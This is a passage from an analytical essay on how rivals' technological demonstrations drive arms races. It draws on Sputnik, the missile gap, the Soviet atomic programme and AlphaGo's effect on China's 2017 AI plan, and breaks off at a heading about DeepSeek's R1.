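This reasoning did not account for how the Americans had organised their work, which *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a study of Eisenhower's presidency, describes. They had kept their satellite programme separate from their missiles so that they could share its results with foreign scientists and avoid delaying weapons. The navy was developing a new, low-priority rocket, Vanguard, for the satellite programme. An army Jupiter-C rocket had climbed 682 miles in September 1956, high enough to release a satellite, but its designer, Wernher von Braun, had orders not to put one in the nose cone.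 After Sputnik, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower that the army could have launched a satellite at least a year earlier.

Eisenhower had promised a satellite for December, but on the 6th reporters watched Vanguard explode on its launch pad. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik". Vanguard didn't use a military rocket, so the explosion was not evidence about American missiles, but it seemed to confirm the fears Sputnik had raised. Eight weeks later a Jupiter-C put the first American satellite into orbit, and by the end of 1960 the United States had launched 31.

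### What Eisenhower knew

Sputnik did not surprise Eisenhower. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley quote his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, who recalled Eisenhower saying that he had worried about such a launch for at least three years. Eisenhower cared about the launch as evidence about Soviet missiles, and he had information about those missiles that the public lacked. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the period, that one photographed the ICBM test site in Kazakhstan three weeks before the Soviet announcement, and another flew directly over the site two days afterwards.

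Eisenhower concluded that the Soviet Union was still testing its missile, had made no preparations to deploy it and was at most a few months ahead. He was right, but the U-2 photographs did not fully justify his confidence. They covered the test sites but missed most of the places where missiles might have stood, so they could not establish how many there were. Eisenhower's stronger argument was that American bombers could destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation, and that neither country's missiles would have even a small fraction of the bombers' power for some time.

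He even saw an advantage in the launch. The United States was developing reconnaissance satellites and wanted other countries to accept that satellites could pass overhead. No government protested when Sputnik passed over its territory. According to NASA's history of the episode, Quarles said four days after the launch that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn".

Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, advised Eisenhower to tell the public that American aircraft could photograph the Soviet Union. This would have answered many of Eisenhower's critics, but he refused because it would have endangered the flights. He therefore had to ask Americans to trust his judgement without showing them its basis. Green and Long describe the same trade-off between revealing and protecting a capability in the case of secret weapons.

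### Who was alarmed

Opinion polls from the time give little support to the many accounts of mass panic after Sputnik. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them a year later at a meeting recorded in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). In one national survey, 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was still at least level. In a Gallup sample from Washington and Chicago, only half saw Sputnik as a blow to American prestige, and 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance. A Minnesota newspaper found that 65% of people in the state thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days.

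Some of this calm came from ignorance. Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. In Baltimore, only about 17% had a realistic idea of what one was, and weeks of heavy press coverage hardly changed that. The polls may also have understated people's unease; the reporter Samuel Lubell thought people in New Jersey were more worried than they appeared. Eisenhower's approval fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, though the economy was weak and he had sent troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas.

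Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it was in Washington. Officials and politicians judged public feeling by the amount of news coverage and acted on that. Eisenhower made a similar mistake, or at least received similar reports. He told his National Security Council in November that fear had "pervaded the population".

Many of the people who raised the alarm most loudly had something to gain. Senator Stuart Symington, a possible Democratic candidate for president in 1960, immediately blamed Eisenhower's spending cuts and, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Sputnik*, demanded a special session of Congress. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate and another possible candidate, began planning hearings on the night of the launch, one of his aides later recalled. He held them in a subcommittee he chaired, which kept Symington from leading the inquiry. In January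 1958 Johnson told fellow Democrats that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth". Yet Time's *The Race to Come* pointed out that the same Congress had cut the defence budget by about $2 billion in 1957, despite Eisenhower's public pleas.

The armed services and their suppliers also had an interest in alarm. Von Braun begged the incoming defence secretary to "turn us loose" and promised a satellite in 60 days. The editor of *Aviation Week*, a magazine for the aircraft industry, accused the government of deciding the country's future on a golf course. Scientists saw a chance of more research money. But people with an interest in alarm may also be sincere. Gene Poteat, who worked on missile guidance at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1950s, told a panel recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that engineers in the industry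 believed they were behind. They worked on Air Force contracts and had adopted the Air Force's view.

Eisenhower was a poor advocate for calm, because reporters could find evidence of danger in his own answers. At his first press conference after the launch, he said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but also that he wished the country were further ahead in missiles, that the satellite's weight had astonished scientists and that the Soviets had probably gained a psychological advantage. He was probably right about that advantage. *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), a United States Information Agency review of foreign opinion two weeks after the launch, found that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that allies were worried about the military balance.

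### The response and what was already under way

The Gaither Committee, which Eisenhower had appointed in April 1957, before Sputnik, gave the alarm official support. He had asked it to assess a $40 billion plan for shelters against nuclear attack, but in November it went much further and recommended increasing the planned first force of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240. Its most urgent measures would have added $3 billion to $5 billion a year to defence spending for five years. The committee warned that by 1959 American bombers on the ground might be almost defenceless against a Soviet missile attack.

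The historian David Snead criticised the committee for judging the danger by its estimate of what a Soviet attack could do, without ever asking how likely the Soviet Union was to risk one. Eisenhower told his advisers that if they were sitting in the Kremlin, they would probably adopt the recommendations in full, whatever the effect on their people. He thought a free economy could not bear the cost so easily. Within weeks somebody leaked the report, and the *Washington Post* reported that the country was in the gravest danger in its history.

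The final response was larger than Eisenhower wanted but smaller than the committee wanted. *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the civilian side of the response. The table compares the main measures with what the United States was already doing.

| Area | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Defence budget | Congress cuts about $2 billion in 1957 | Rises by about $2 billion |
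| Missiles | Spending grows from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, on at least nine programmes | About a dozen strategic weapons programmes receive new or faster funding |
| Military research | Each service runs its own projects | The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opens in 1958 |
| Space | Vanguard and a spy satellite are in development | The civilian space agency NASA opens in 1958, and its budget later approaches 5% of federal spending |
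| Science and education | Officials plan more support for mathematics and science teaching | Science foundation funding triples in a year, and the National Defense Education Act follows in 1958 |

Sputnik explains only part of the right-hand column. Defence spending rose by about as much as Congress had cut it a few months earlier. NASA's budget peaked in the 1960s, after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space and President John F. Kennedy committed the country to landing on the moon. Marion Folsom, the minister responsible for education, recalled that he and Eisenhower had turned towards mathematics and science before Sputnik, because a dispute over segregated schools was blocking their plan to build classrooms. Sputnik helped them get the new plan through Congress but also made it harder to keep the plan small.

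The clearest sign of escalation is that Eisenhower agreed to spending he thought unnecessary. As an invented example, suppose that extra missiles cost $2 billion and a president sees a 5% chance that they will prevent a $20 billion loss. The expected benefit is $1 billion, so the president should refuse. But if refusing would also bring charges of complacency that the president would spend another $1.5 billion of public money to avoid, agreeing becomes the better choice, even though the rival is no more dangerous than before. A rival's display of a capability can therefore have a larger effect through domestic politics than through the leader's own estimate of the threat.

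A leader can also limit this effect. *Eisenhower for Our Time* counts the $2 billion as a modest victory, because the Gaither Committee had asked for more and Eisenhower could not reveal his best evidence. He also made changes that cost little, such as appointing a science adviser and putting one official in charge of all missile development. The same pressure would probably have produced a larger build-up under a less confident president, or one without a general's reputation.

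### How four missiles became hundreds

Critics of Eisenhower soon warned of a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in ICBMs. Khrushchev encouraged them by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and by boasting that its factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to Greg Thielmann in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, when Khrushchev's son asked him why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

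The rocket that launched Sputnik was a poor weapon. It was large partly because Soviet engineers could not yet build light warheads and instruments, and each launcher needed a huge amount of equipment. The Soviet Union deployed it at only one site and focused on developing better missiles. Late in 1959 Khrushchev also decided to cut conventional forces and spend more on consumer goods. The historian Timothy Naftali told the JFK Library panel that Khrushchev was choosing to stay behind for several years and feared that the United States would exploit his weakness if it found out.

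American forecasts assumed a large and steady build-up. Most of the figures below come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains a 1968 review by CIA officer Howard Stoertz. The individual services' forecasts come from Bird and Bird.

| Date of forecast | Soviet ICBMs or launchers expected by mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
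| 1960, Air Force | About 200 |
| 1960, Army and Navy | About 50 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 already in service |
| Later finding | 4 |

The forecasters had little evidence about missile production or deployment, and they reasoned that this did not prove a lack of missiles. Most of them also assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a surprise attack. The journalist Fred Kaplan thinks they were slow to accept that there were few missiles because it challenged their whole view of Soviet aims. They had earlier predicted 500 Soviet bombers, partly because Soviet pilots at a 1955 air show had flown the same aircraft past foreign observers several times. When the bombers failed to appear, they decided that the Soviets must be building missiles instead and forecast 500 missiles.

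Early forecasts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it tried, and politicians compared these with the number that the United States actually planned to build. Until January 1960, the Defense Department did not present estimates of how many the Soviets probably would build. The Air Force had an interest in high estimates because it would operate most of the new American missiles. It gave the highest ones and leaked them to the press, which made the error worse. The Army and Navy came closer to the truth, but officials discounted their figures because both services stood to lose money to the Air Force.

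Even a refusal to discuss the forecasts could add to the alarm. When Dulles, the head of the CIA, would not tell senators what the latest estimate contained, Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12. According to the historian John Prados, the *New York Times* reported the next day that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead. Khrushchev may have known how well his boasts were working, because the Soviet Union had recruited William Whalen, an American army officer with access to the estimates.

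### What the bluff gained and what it cost

Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. In February 1961, about two weeks after he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters informally that there was no evidence of one. Kennedy read the headline in bed and telephoned McNamara in a fury, as Reeves recounts in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. Official estimates took longer to change. The first successful Corona spy satellite, flown in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 Corona had photographed enough territory to rule out a large hidden missile force. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

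The United States had been ahead throughout. Its first ICBM was ready in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union's, and the Soviets never had more in service than the United States during the years of the supposed gap. The number of ICBMs was also the wrong measure of American safety. Time argued in *The Missile Gap Flap* that a country that does not plan to strike first needs enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, and that if it has those, a shortage of missiles matters little.

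Kennedy's government nevertheless decided to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a new ICBM that could be launched much faster. Kaplan reports that the bomber command wanted 10,000, the Joint Chiefs of Staff 2,000 and the White House 600. When Kennedy asked why he had chosen 1,000, McNamara answered that he could not get the chiefs to accept fewer. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric, who was McNamara's deputy, recalled months of argument. The Air Force feared falling behind the Navy because of the Navy's submarine missiles, and even persuaded the labour secretary, who had come to settle strikes at missile sites, to lobby Kennedy on its behalf.

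Khrushchev's boasts seem to have gained him little. Late in 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Berlin, a city deep inside East Germany where they kept troops, but NATO held firm and the deadline passed. Naftali judges that Khrushchev did not understand that his bluffing encouraged the Americans to shift the military balance further against him.

Tullock's contest model, with the same prize of 100 as before, shows how that can happen. If a state knows that its rival is spending 9, it spends 21, and the rival wins 30% of the time. If the rival still spends 9 but convinces the state that it is spending 25, the state spends 25 too, and the rival's chance falls to about 26%. If the rival convinces the state that it is spending 81, the state spends only 9, and the rival's chance rises to 50%. In this model, a bluff helps the rival only if it makes catching up look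 hopeless. Few Americans thought catching up with the Soviets was hopeless, and the Gaither Committee believed that more money would make it possible.

The build-up was a response to real Soviet achievements as well as to bluff. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first and launched the first satellites, and Stoertz's review treats those successes as the main influence on analysts and the public. Bird and Bird list deceptive announcements as one of five causes of the missile gap, along with Soviet secrecy, limited intelligence, biased analysis and the genuine missile tests. The tests and satellites made Khrushchev's boasts believable, and the boasts then made it harder for any American leader to treat those achievements as minor.

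The size of the Minuteman force also shows that correcting an exaggeration does not undo its effects. In Kaplan's account, senior defence officials understood by about March 1961 that the gap did not exist, and by the autumn the official estimates no longer showed one. But the services had already made their plans, and members of Congress had promised their voters more missiles. When Kennedy suggested reducing the number, he was told that the Soviet Union might start a large programme the next day and be ahead in four years, an argument for the missiles that did not depend on what the satellites had found.

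### The Gilpatric speech

Kennedy's advisers then had to decide whether to let Khrushchev know that they knew he had been bluffing. Gilpatric revealed it publicly on 21 October 1961, in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. He said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles of all kinds that could deliver nuclear weapons. He claimed that after a surprise attack it could still strike back with a force "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". He added that Americans did not have to take "Kremlin boasts" at face value. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts from the speech.

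The claim was well founded. A month earlier, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a secret memorandum to Kennedy's military adviser, had counted nearly 900 American bombers and missiles on alert, with almost 1,500 weapons. It put the force available with a day's notice at some 2,300 bombers and missiles, with about 3,400 weapons.

The speech deliberately revealed US capability, with the president's approval. Kennedy read it in advance, his national security adviser drafted parts of it, and the secretary of state made changes. Gilpatric later said its main aims were to convince the Soviet Union that the United States would meet any threat to Berlin, over which Khrushchev had issued a new ultimatum in June, and to persuade NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces. In another interview, with the broadcaster WGBH, he said the government also wanted to correct any impression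 of weakness after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April. He found that the speech made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier, but he did not claim to know its effect on Khrushchev.

It showed Khrushchev that the Americans knew how weak he was, and that his allies and everyone he had tried to impress now knew it too. He already knew roughly how strong the United States was, since American missile programmes were public and he had read American intelligence.

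### Whether the speech helped put missiles in Cuba

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles secretly to Cuba. An American U-2 discovered them in October, and the two countries came close to war before he withdrew them. Naftali argues that the Gilpatric speech pushed Khrushchev towards sending the missiles. His security strategy depended on the Americans not discovering how few missiles he had, so the speech left him without one. According to Soviet records, he told his colleagues that the Americans would now play the game of strength that the Soviets had been playing. He responded by applying pressure around the world. Naftali thinks Khrushchev had several motives in 1962, but the strongest was a deep insecurity caused by the Americans' new confidence.

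This account makes military sense because the Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, but its shorter-range missiles could do so from Cuba. Sending them there was a quick way to reduce the American lead. In models of races, a competitor that is behind may take more risk when it cannot catch up by ordinary effort, and the Cuban deployment was an extreme case of this.

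Other historians emphasise events that had little to do with the speech. In *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok conclude from newly released Soviet files that Khrushchev resented American assertiveness in Europe and feared that Kennedy would invade Cuba, overthrow Fidel Castro and humiliate the Soviet Union. He had reason to fear an invasion, because Kennedy was already pursuing a campaign of sabotage and assassination plots against Castro. The National Security Archive (2024) traces the crisis partly to that campaign and partly to Khrushchev's own deceptive deployment. According to a historian interviewed by HistoryNet, Khrushchev also meant to announce the missiles at the United Nations in November, once they were ready, and then bargain over Berlin, Laos and nuclear testing.

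An older explanation is that Khrushchev came away from meeting Kennedy at Vienna in June 1961 thinking him weak. If so, Gilpatric's mistake would have been to speak too late or too softly. Naftali rejects this reading of the summit. Khrushchev had decided before he left Moscow to threaten Kennedy over Berlin, and Kennedy stood firm through the summer. On that evidence, Khrushchev had less reason to doubt American resolve in 1962 than a year earlier, which fits poorly with the idea that perceived weakness tempted him.

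These explanations are partly compatible. Fear for Cuba explains why Khrushchev chose the island, but he could have tried to protect Castro with troops and conventional weapons. Soviet military weakness and the wish for leverage better explain why he sent nuclear missiles that could reach American cities. He does not seem to have wanted to use them. In *MAD, not Marx* (2018), Craig and Radchenko show that Khrushchev was convinced by the mid-1950s that nuclear war must never happen, even though he kept threatening it. The missiles in Cuba look like another attempt to frighten the United States, this time with weapons he actually had.

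It is harder to tell how much the publicity of the speech mattered. American superiority would have worried Khrushchev even if Gilpatric had stayed silent, and in the seven months between the speech and the decision on Cuba, the United States kept adding missiles and pressuring Castro. Naftali's evidence best supports the claim that Khrushchev reacted because he could no longer bluff. It does not show that he would have reacted less if the United States had called his bluff in private.

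Kennedy could have told Khrushchev privately what the satellites had found. He had a secret channel to Khrushchev, through which he had already offered a joint space programme and a compromise on nuclear testing. Naftali found no sign that anyone in the government proposed using it for this. A private message would have left Khrushchev just as far behind, but he would not have had to restore his reputation in front of his allies and rivals. Kennedy also wanted to reassure the American public and NATO, who had believed in the missile gap too, and a private message would not have done that.

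## How a demonstration proves that a thing can be done

A government may put off a project because it doubts that the technology will work. A rival's success removes that doubt, even if the rival keeps its design secret. The information that a technology works is a feasibility signal. It gives other states a reason to start a programme even if they don't fear the rival, and the rival can't remove that reason by making promises about its intentions. Sputnik, by contrast, frightened Americans, but their engineers learned little from it about whether a satellite could reach orbit, because the army could have launched one a year earlier.

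### When a rival's success is good news

Most patent-race models assume that everyone knows how hard the research is, and in them a competitor slows down or quits when its rival pulls ahead. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, dropped that assumption and found that a firm should have mixed feelings about a rival's success at an intermediate stage. The rival is now closer to winning, but its success may also mean that the project is easier than the firm had feared, which Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" The follower may slow down or speed up, depending on which effect is larger.

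Suppose a project costs 30 and, if it works, would be worth 50 to a state that came second. A state that is 40% confident it will work expects 0.4 × 50 = 20 from it and does not start. Then a rival shows that it works. The state now expects the full 50 and starts, although it has no more money or ambition than before and has seen none of the rival's plans.

Coming first might be worth more, say 70. At 40% confidence, the expected value is still only 28, less than the cost of 30. The table shows the state's expected gain, after subtracting that cost, at other levels of confidence. It assumes that the state would come first if it started before the rival had succeeded.

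| Confidence that the project works | Expected gain before the rival succeeds | Gain after the rival succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −16 | 20 |
| 40% | −2 | 20 |
| 60% | 12 | 20 |
| 90% | 33 | 20 |

If the state's confidence is below about 43%, the demonstration makes it start a project it would otherwise have skipped. Between 43% and 71%, it would have started anyway, but the demonstration still leaves it better off. Above 71%, the demonstration leaves it worse off, because the state has lost first place and learned little.

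Choi's title refers to the hazard rate, the chance of making a discovery in the next period if it has not come yet. Suppose a project is either easy, with a 50% chance of a breakthrough each year, or hard, with a 5% chance, and both sides think these are equally likely. The average wait is two years if the project is easy and 20 if it is hard, so each side expects to wait 11 years. If one side breaks through in the first year, the other should raise its estimate of the chance that the project is easy to 91% and expect to wait less than four years. If the first side fails that year, the other should lower its estimate to 34% and expect to wait almost 14 years.

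In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), firms become more pessimistic as time passes without success, so they cut their research and may leave the race. Research in a field can therefore dwindle because everyone in it has failed, and one success will change the most minds at that point.

A firm that announces it has solved a hard intermediate problem may bring discouraged competitors back into the race. Choi thought that this might explain why firms sometimes shelve their own innovations. Similarly, knowing that a state's secret weapon works can help a rival more than many of the details that security officers guard.

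A doubtful government can also pay for research before deciding whether to build. At 40% confidence that the project will work, it makes sense to spend 3 on a study that will settle the question, because a 40% chance of a gain of 20 is worth 8. Such a government would fund a laboratory and put off the factories, much as the Soviet Union did with its atomic project until August 1945.

### The Soviet atomic project before and after Hiroshima

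Soviet scientists had been thinking about a bomb for years. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He took this secrecy as a sign that they were probably working on a weapon, and he warned Stalin. Spies then provided better evidence. *A remembrance* (2023), a partisan Red Phoenix article that draws on David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, names the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the British official John Cairncross among the sources whose information reached Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief. Beria alerted Stalin, but the battle of Stalingrad was under way and early progress was slow.

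At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Harry Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin hardly seemed interested. As the writer Sarah Pruitt points out, Soviet intelligence already knew about the bomb.

On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an order of the State Defense Committee (1945) that reorganised the Soviet atomic effort. A Special Committee under Beria took charge of everything from uranium prospecting, including in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, to the production of a bomb. Boris Vannikov gave up running the munitions ministry to head a new directorate for the work. The directorate could spend money without registering its staff with the financial authorities, and outside bodies could not ask about its work.

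By the time of the order, the Soviet leaders had little doubt that a bomb would work, so proof of feasibility is a weak explanation for it. If spies had already made them 90% confident, the explosion could add only ten points. According to Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR reacted to the atomic bombings of Japan*, they had long known that the Americans were developing a powerful weapon but had not grasped the scale of its effects. The explosion therefore taught them more about the value of a bomb than about whether one would work. The end of the war also freed factories and people, including the munitions minister, whom Stalin could hardly have spared in 1943.

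Still, the last ten percentage points of confidence may have mattered. Suppose the full programme costs 48 instead of 30. At 90% confidence, a bomb worth 50 has an expected value of 45, which is less than the programme costs. At 100%, the expected value rises to 50, which is enough to justify the expense. The closer the cost is to the bomb's value, the smaller the doubt needed to hold up the programme. Intelligence reports also leave doubts that the destruction of a city would remove, since a spy may be mistaken or an enemy may have planted the information.

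The American success also showed which designs worked. In June 1946, the USSR Council of Ministers' resolution *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) assigned a new design bureau to develop two bombs, one equivalent to the plutonium device that the Americans had tested in New Mexico and the other to the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Soviet designers already knew that both types could work. The Soviets had also stolen details, and Beria's orders in August 1945 were to get more. The United States had published an official account of its project six days after Hiroshima.

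In the Soviet case, we cannot separate the effect of knowing that a bomb was possible from the effect of knowing how to build one. The Soviet Union would very probably have built a bomb without Hiroshima, since it was already trying. But the programme became larger and more urgent in August 1945, and it went ahead despite the American offer of international control in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

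The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris a few days later. Americans already knew that atomic bombs worked, but now they learned that Soviet scientists could build one, about four years before the date the CIA had considered most likely.

The news revived an argument about the hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody had shown that it was possible. In October the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by Robert Oppenheimer, thought a determined effort to build it had a better than even chance of success within five years, but they recommended against making that effort. Most of them also argued that American work on the weapon would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own. Truman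 decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead. The design American scientists had in mind at the time did not work, and they did not find one that did until 1951.

Truman's government started the hydrogen bomb project while its feasibility was still in doubt. In the terms of the earlier example, a weapon worth 50 has an expected value of 25 at 50% confidence, which is less than its cost of 30. If a government values the weapon at 80 because it believes it would be in grave danger without it, the expected value rises to 40 and the project goes ahead. The Soviet test raised the value that American officials put on a hydrogen bomb but barely changed their confidence that it would work. The test therefore belongs with the fear of falling behind, although historians of the arms race often put it in the same chain as Hiroshima.

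On the same day, Truman ordered a review of American strategy, which produced the policy paper NSC-68 in April 1950. NSC-68 called for a rapid build-up of conventional and nuclear forces, partly because officials expected the Soviet Union to have enough bombs for a devastating surprise attack by 1954. Truman did not commit the money at first, but after North Korea invaded the South in June, American defence spending more than tripled within three years. The Soviet test helps explain why officials wrote the paper, though the Communist victory in China in October 1949 had also alarmed Washington. The Korean War explains much more of the spending than the test does.

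In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and the engineer Vannevar Bush discussed postponing the first full test of a hydrogen bomb, partly because showing that the bomb worked might spur Soviet work. The test took place that November. Soviet physicists had already been working on hydrogen bombs for several years, evidently without waiting for proof that one could be built, and in August 1953 they tested a different design.

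### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

The board game Go had long seemed too hard for computers. In 2014, according to the news site Quartz, a machine that could beat the best players still seemed a decade away. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the top-ranked player. Less than two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

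If AlphaGo was a feasibility signal to Chinese officials, it concerned the much wider class of tasks that people had thought required human intuition, since the officials had no great need for a machine that plays Go. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, gave an example in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019): because Go roughly resembles warfare, a program that masters it could imply that AI might also help with military decisions.

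The best evidence that AlphaGo influenced the plan comes from two professors who had advised the government on AI. They said that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound effect on Chinese politicians (AI Business, *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*) and compared it to a Sputnik moment. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) also treats the match as a turning point. But Quartz and Ding both took the professors' account from a *New York Times* article, and AI Business gives the same account, so these reports all rest on the same testimony from two people.

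More than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol online, according to the researcher Gabriele de Seta. Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped. The investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote that the country caught an AI fever overnight, though he admitted that the excitement did not quite match America's after Sputnik. De Seta also reports that the match prompted South Korea's government to put 1 trillion won into AI research.

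The dates make AlphaGo an unlikely starting point for Chinese policy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council includes AI in its "Internet+" guideline |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Ministries issue a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 science megaprojects, none of them for AI |
| Late 2016 | The Obama administration publishes three reports on AI |
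| February 2017 | "AI 2.0" becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues its national AI plan |

The guideline summarised in China Law & Practice's *State Council, Guiding Opinions for Actively Enhancing "Internet+" Actions* (2015) came eight months before the first match. Officials wrote the three-year plan to carry out that guideline, according to the opening of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They may well have drafted much of the plan before AlphaGo played.

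The list of megaprojects is even harder to reconcile with a sudden conversion, because it came out four months after Lee Sedol's defeat and left AI off. The government added AI only after the American reports. Ding told Boston Global Forum that those reports had caused a similar jump in Chinese searches and convinced some policymakers that the United States was far ahead in its planning. Kania added that the reports received more attention in China than in the United States. Chinese officials may therefore have been reacting to what they took for an American national strategy as much as to Lee's defeat.

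The State Council's own reasons support the same conclusion. In the plan's opening section, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the Council cites developed countries' AI strategies, the need for a new source of growth and the problems of an ageing population, but does not mention AlphaGo. The omission is weak evidence, since a government would be unlikely to credit its national strategy to a foreign company's game program.

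Chinese bureaucracy can also explain much of the plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) call the plan a legacy of central planning and argue that the science ministry, which was losing influence, used AI to stay relevant. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, made an early case for the ideas behind the megaproject. Pan mentions the shock of AlphaGo's victory but treats AlphaGo as one example among many, and puts more weight on the growth of data and on demand from Chinese cities and factories.

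Private investors also moved quickly. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). Some of those investors must have invested before the government's plan appeared, more than halfway through 2017, although Lee presents the rise as a response to the government's call. AlphaGo may have influenced them more directly than it influenced the planners.

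AI was already on the list of priorities, and AlphaGo probably helped it move up faster. It is hard to measure how much faster, even from the official targets, because they cover different things. The 2016 plan aimed for an AI market of hundreds of billions of yuan by 2018, while the 2017 plan aimed for 150 billion for the "core" industry by 2020.

### Experts and ministers

Specialists and politicians can learn different things from the same demonstration. A few days into AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Zhang Wenqiang, who directed an AI laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Fudan Development Institute that the result was no surprise and compared it to IBM's Deep Blue defeating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For someone like Zhang, AlphaGo changed an already high estimate of what was feasible, while a minister who had never thought about the question might have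 gone from no opinion to near certainty in a week. Because ministers control the money, a demonstration can change a country's effort even if its scientists learn nothing from it.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 seems to have worked in this way. Singer and Sheehan write that Chinese leaders had until then thought of AI mainly as a set of separate applications, such as facial recognition, in which Chinese companies did well. ChatGPT convinced them that China had fallen behind. In April 2023, Chinese regulators still proposed requiring developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which was practically impossible. After scholars protested and companies lobbied, regulators issued much softer final rules that July.

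Going easier on technology companies counts as race escalation if a government accepts more risk in order to catch up. But ChatGPT was not China's only reason for doing so. Its economy had grown by only about 3% in 2022, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips that October.

### When everyone already expects success

A demonstration is a strong signal of feasibility when informed people disagree about whether something can be done, and the signal weakens as they come to agree. When China exploded its first atomic bomb in 1964, governments already knew that such a bomb would work, so the test mattered for what it revealed about China.

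Much of AI is now closer to that position than to the physics of 1940. Developers have found that models improve fairly steadily as they use more computing power, and both developers and outside researchers have published the trends. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites forecasts that by 2030 it will be possible to train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for OpenAI's GPT-4, even allowing for limits on energy, data and chips. Any government can read these forecasts, so when a company releases a model about as good as the trend predicted, its rivals learn who got there first but not much about what is possible. This puts them in the bottom row of the table, where the news is bad and they learn little from it. If they speed up, it is more likely because the gap is narrow, they distrust the leader or people at home are alarmed.

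However, a trend in computing power does not predict every ability. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that researchers do not fully understand how computing power and ability are related, and that new abilities sometimes surprise a model's own developers. OpenAI's o1 model solved 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and its successor o3 scored 25% only months later. Competitors can still learn from such a jump that a method is worth trying.

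Demonstrations can also settle doubts about cost. Suppose a state is sure a project worth 50 will work but thinks it equally likely to cost 30 or 80. The expected cost is 55, so the state waits. If a rival then completes the project for 30, and the state believes it could do the same, the project becomes worth starting. DeepSeek's R1 was partly such a signal, and because the company had published its methods, others could also copy them.

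For a leading developer, the value of secrecy therefore depends on what outsiders already expect. If a model merely continues the trend, hiding it will not keep rivals in doubt about whether they can build one. But a company that announces an unexpected ability tells its competitors that the search is worth the money, even if it withholds the model, and that may be what they were least sure of.

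## How the United States reacted to DeepSeek's R1

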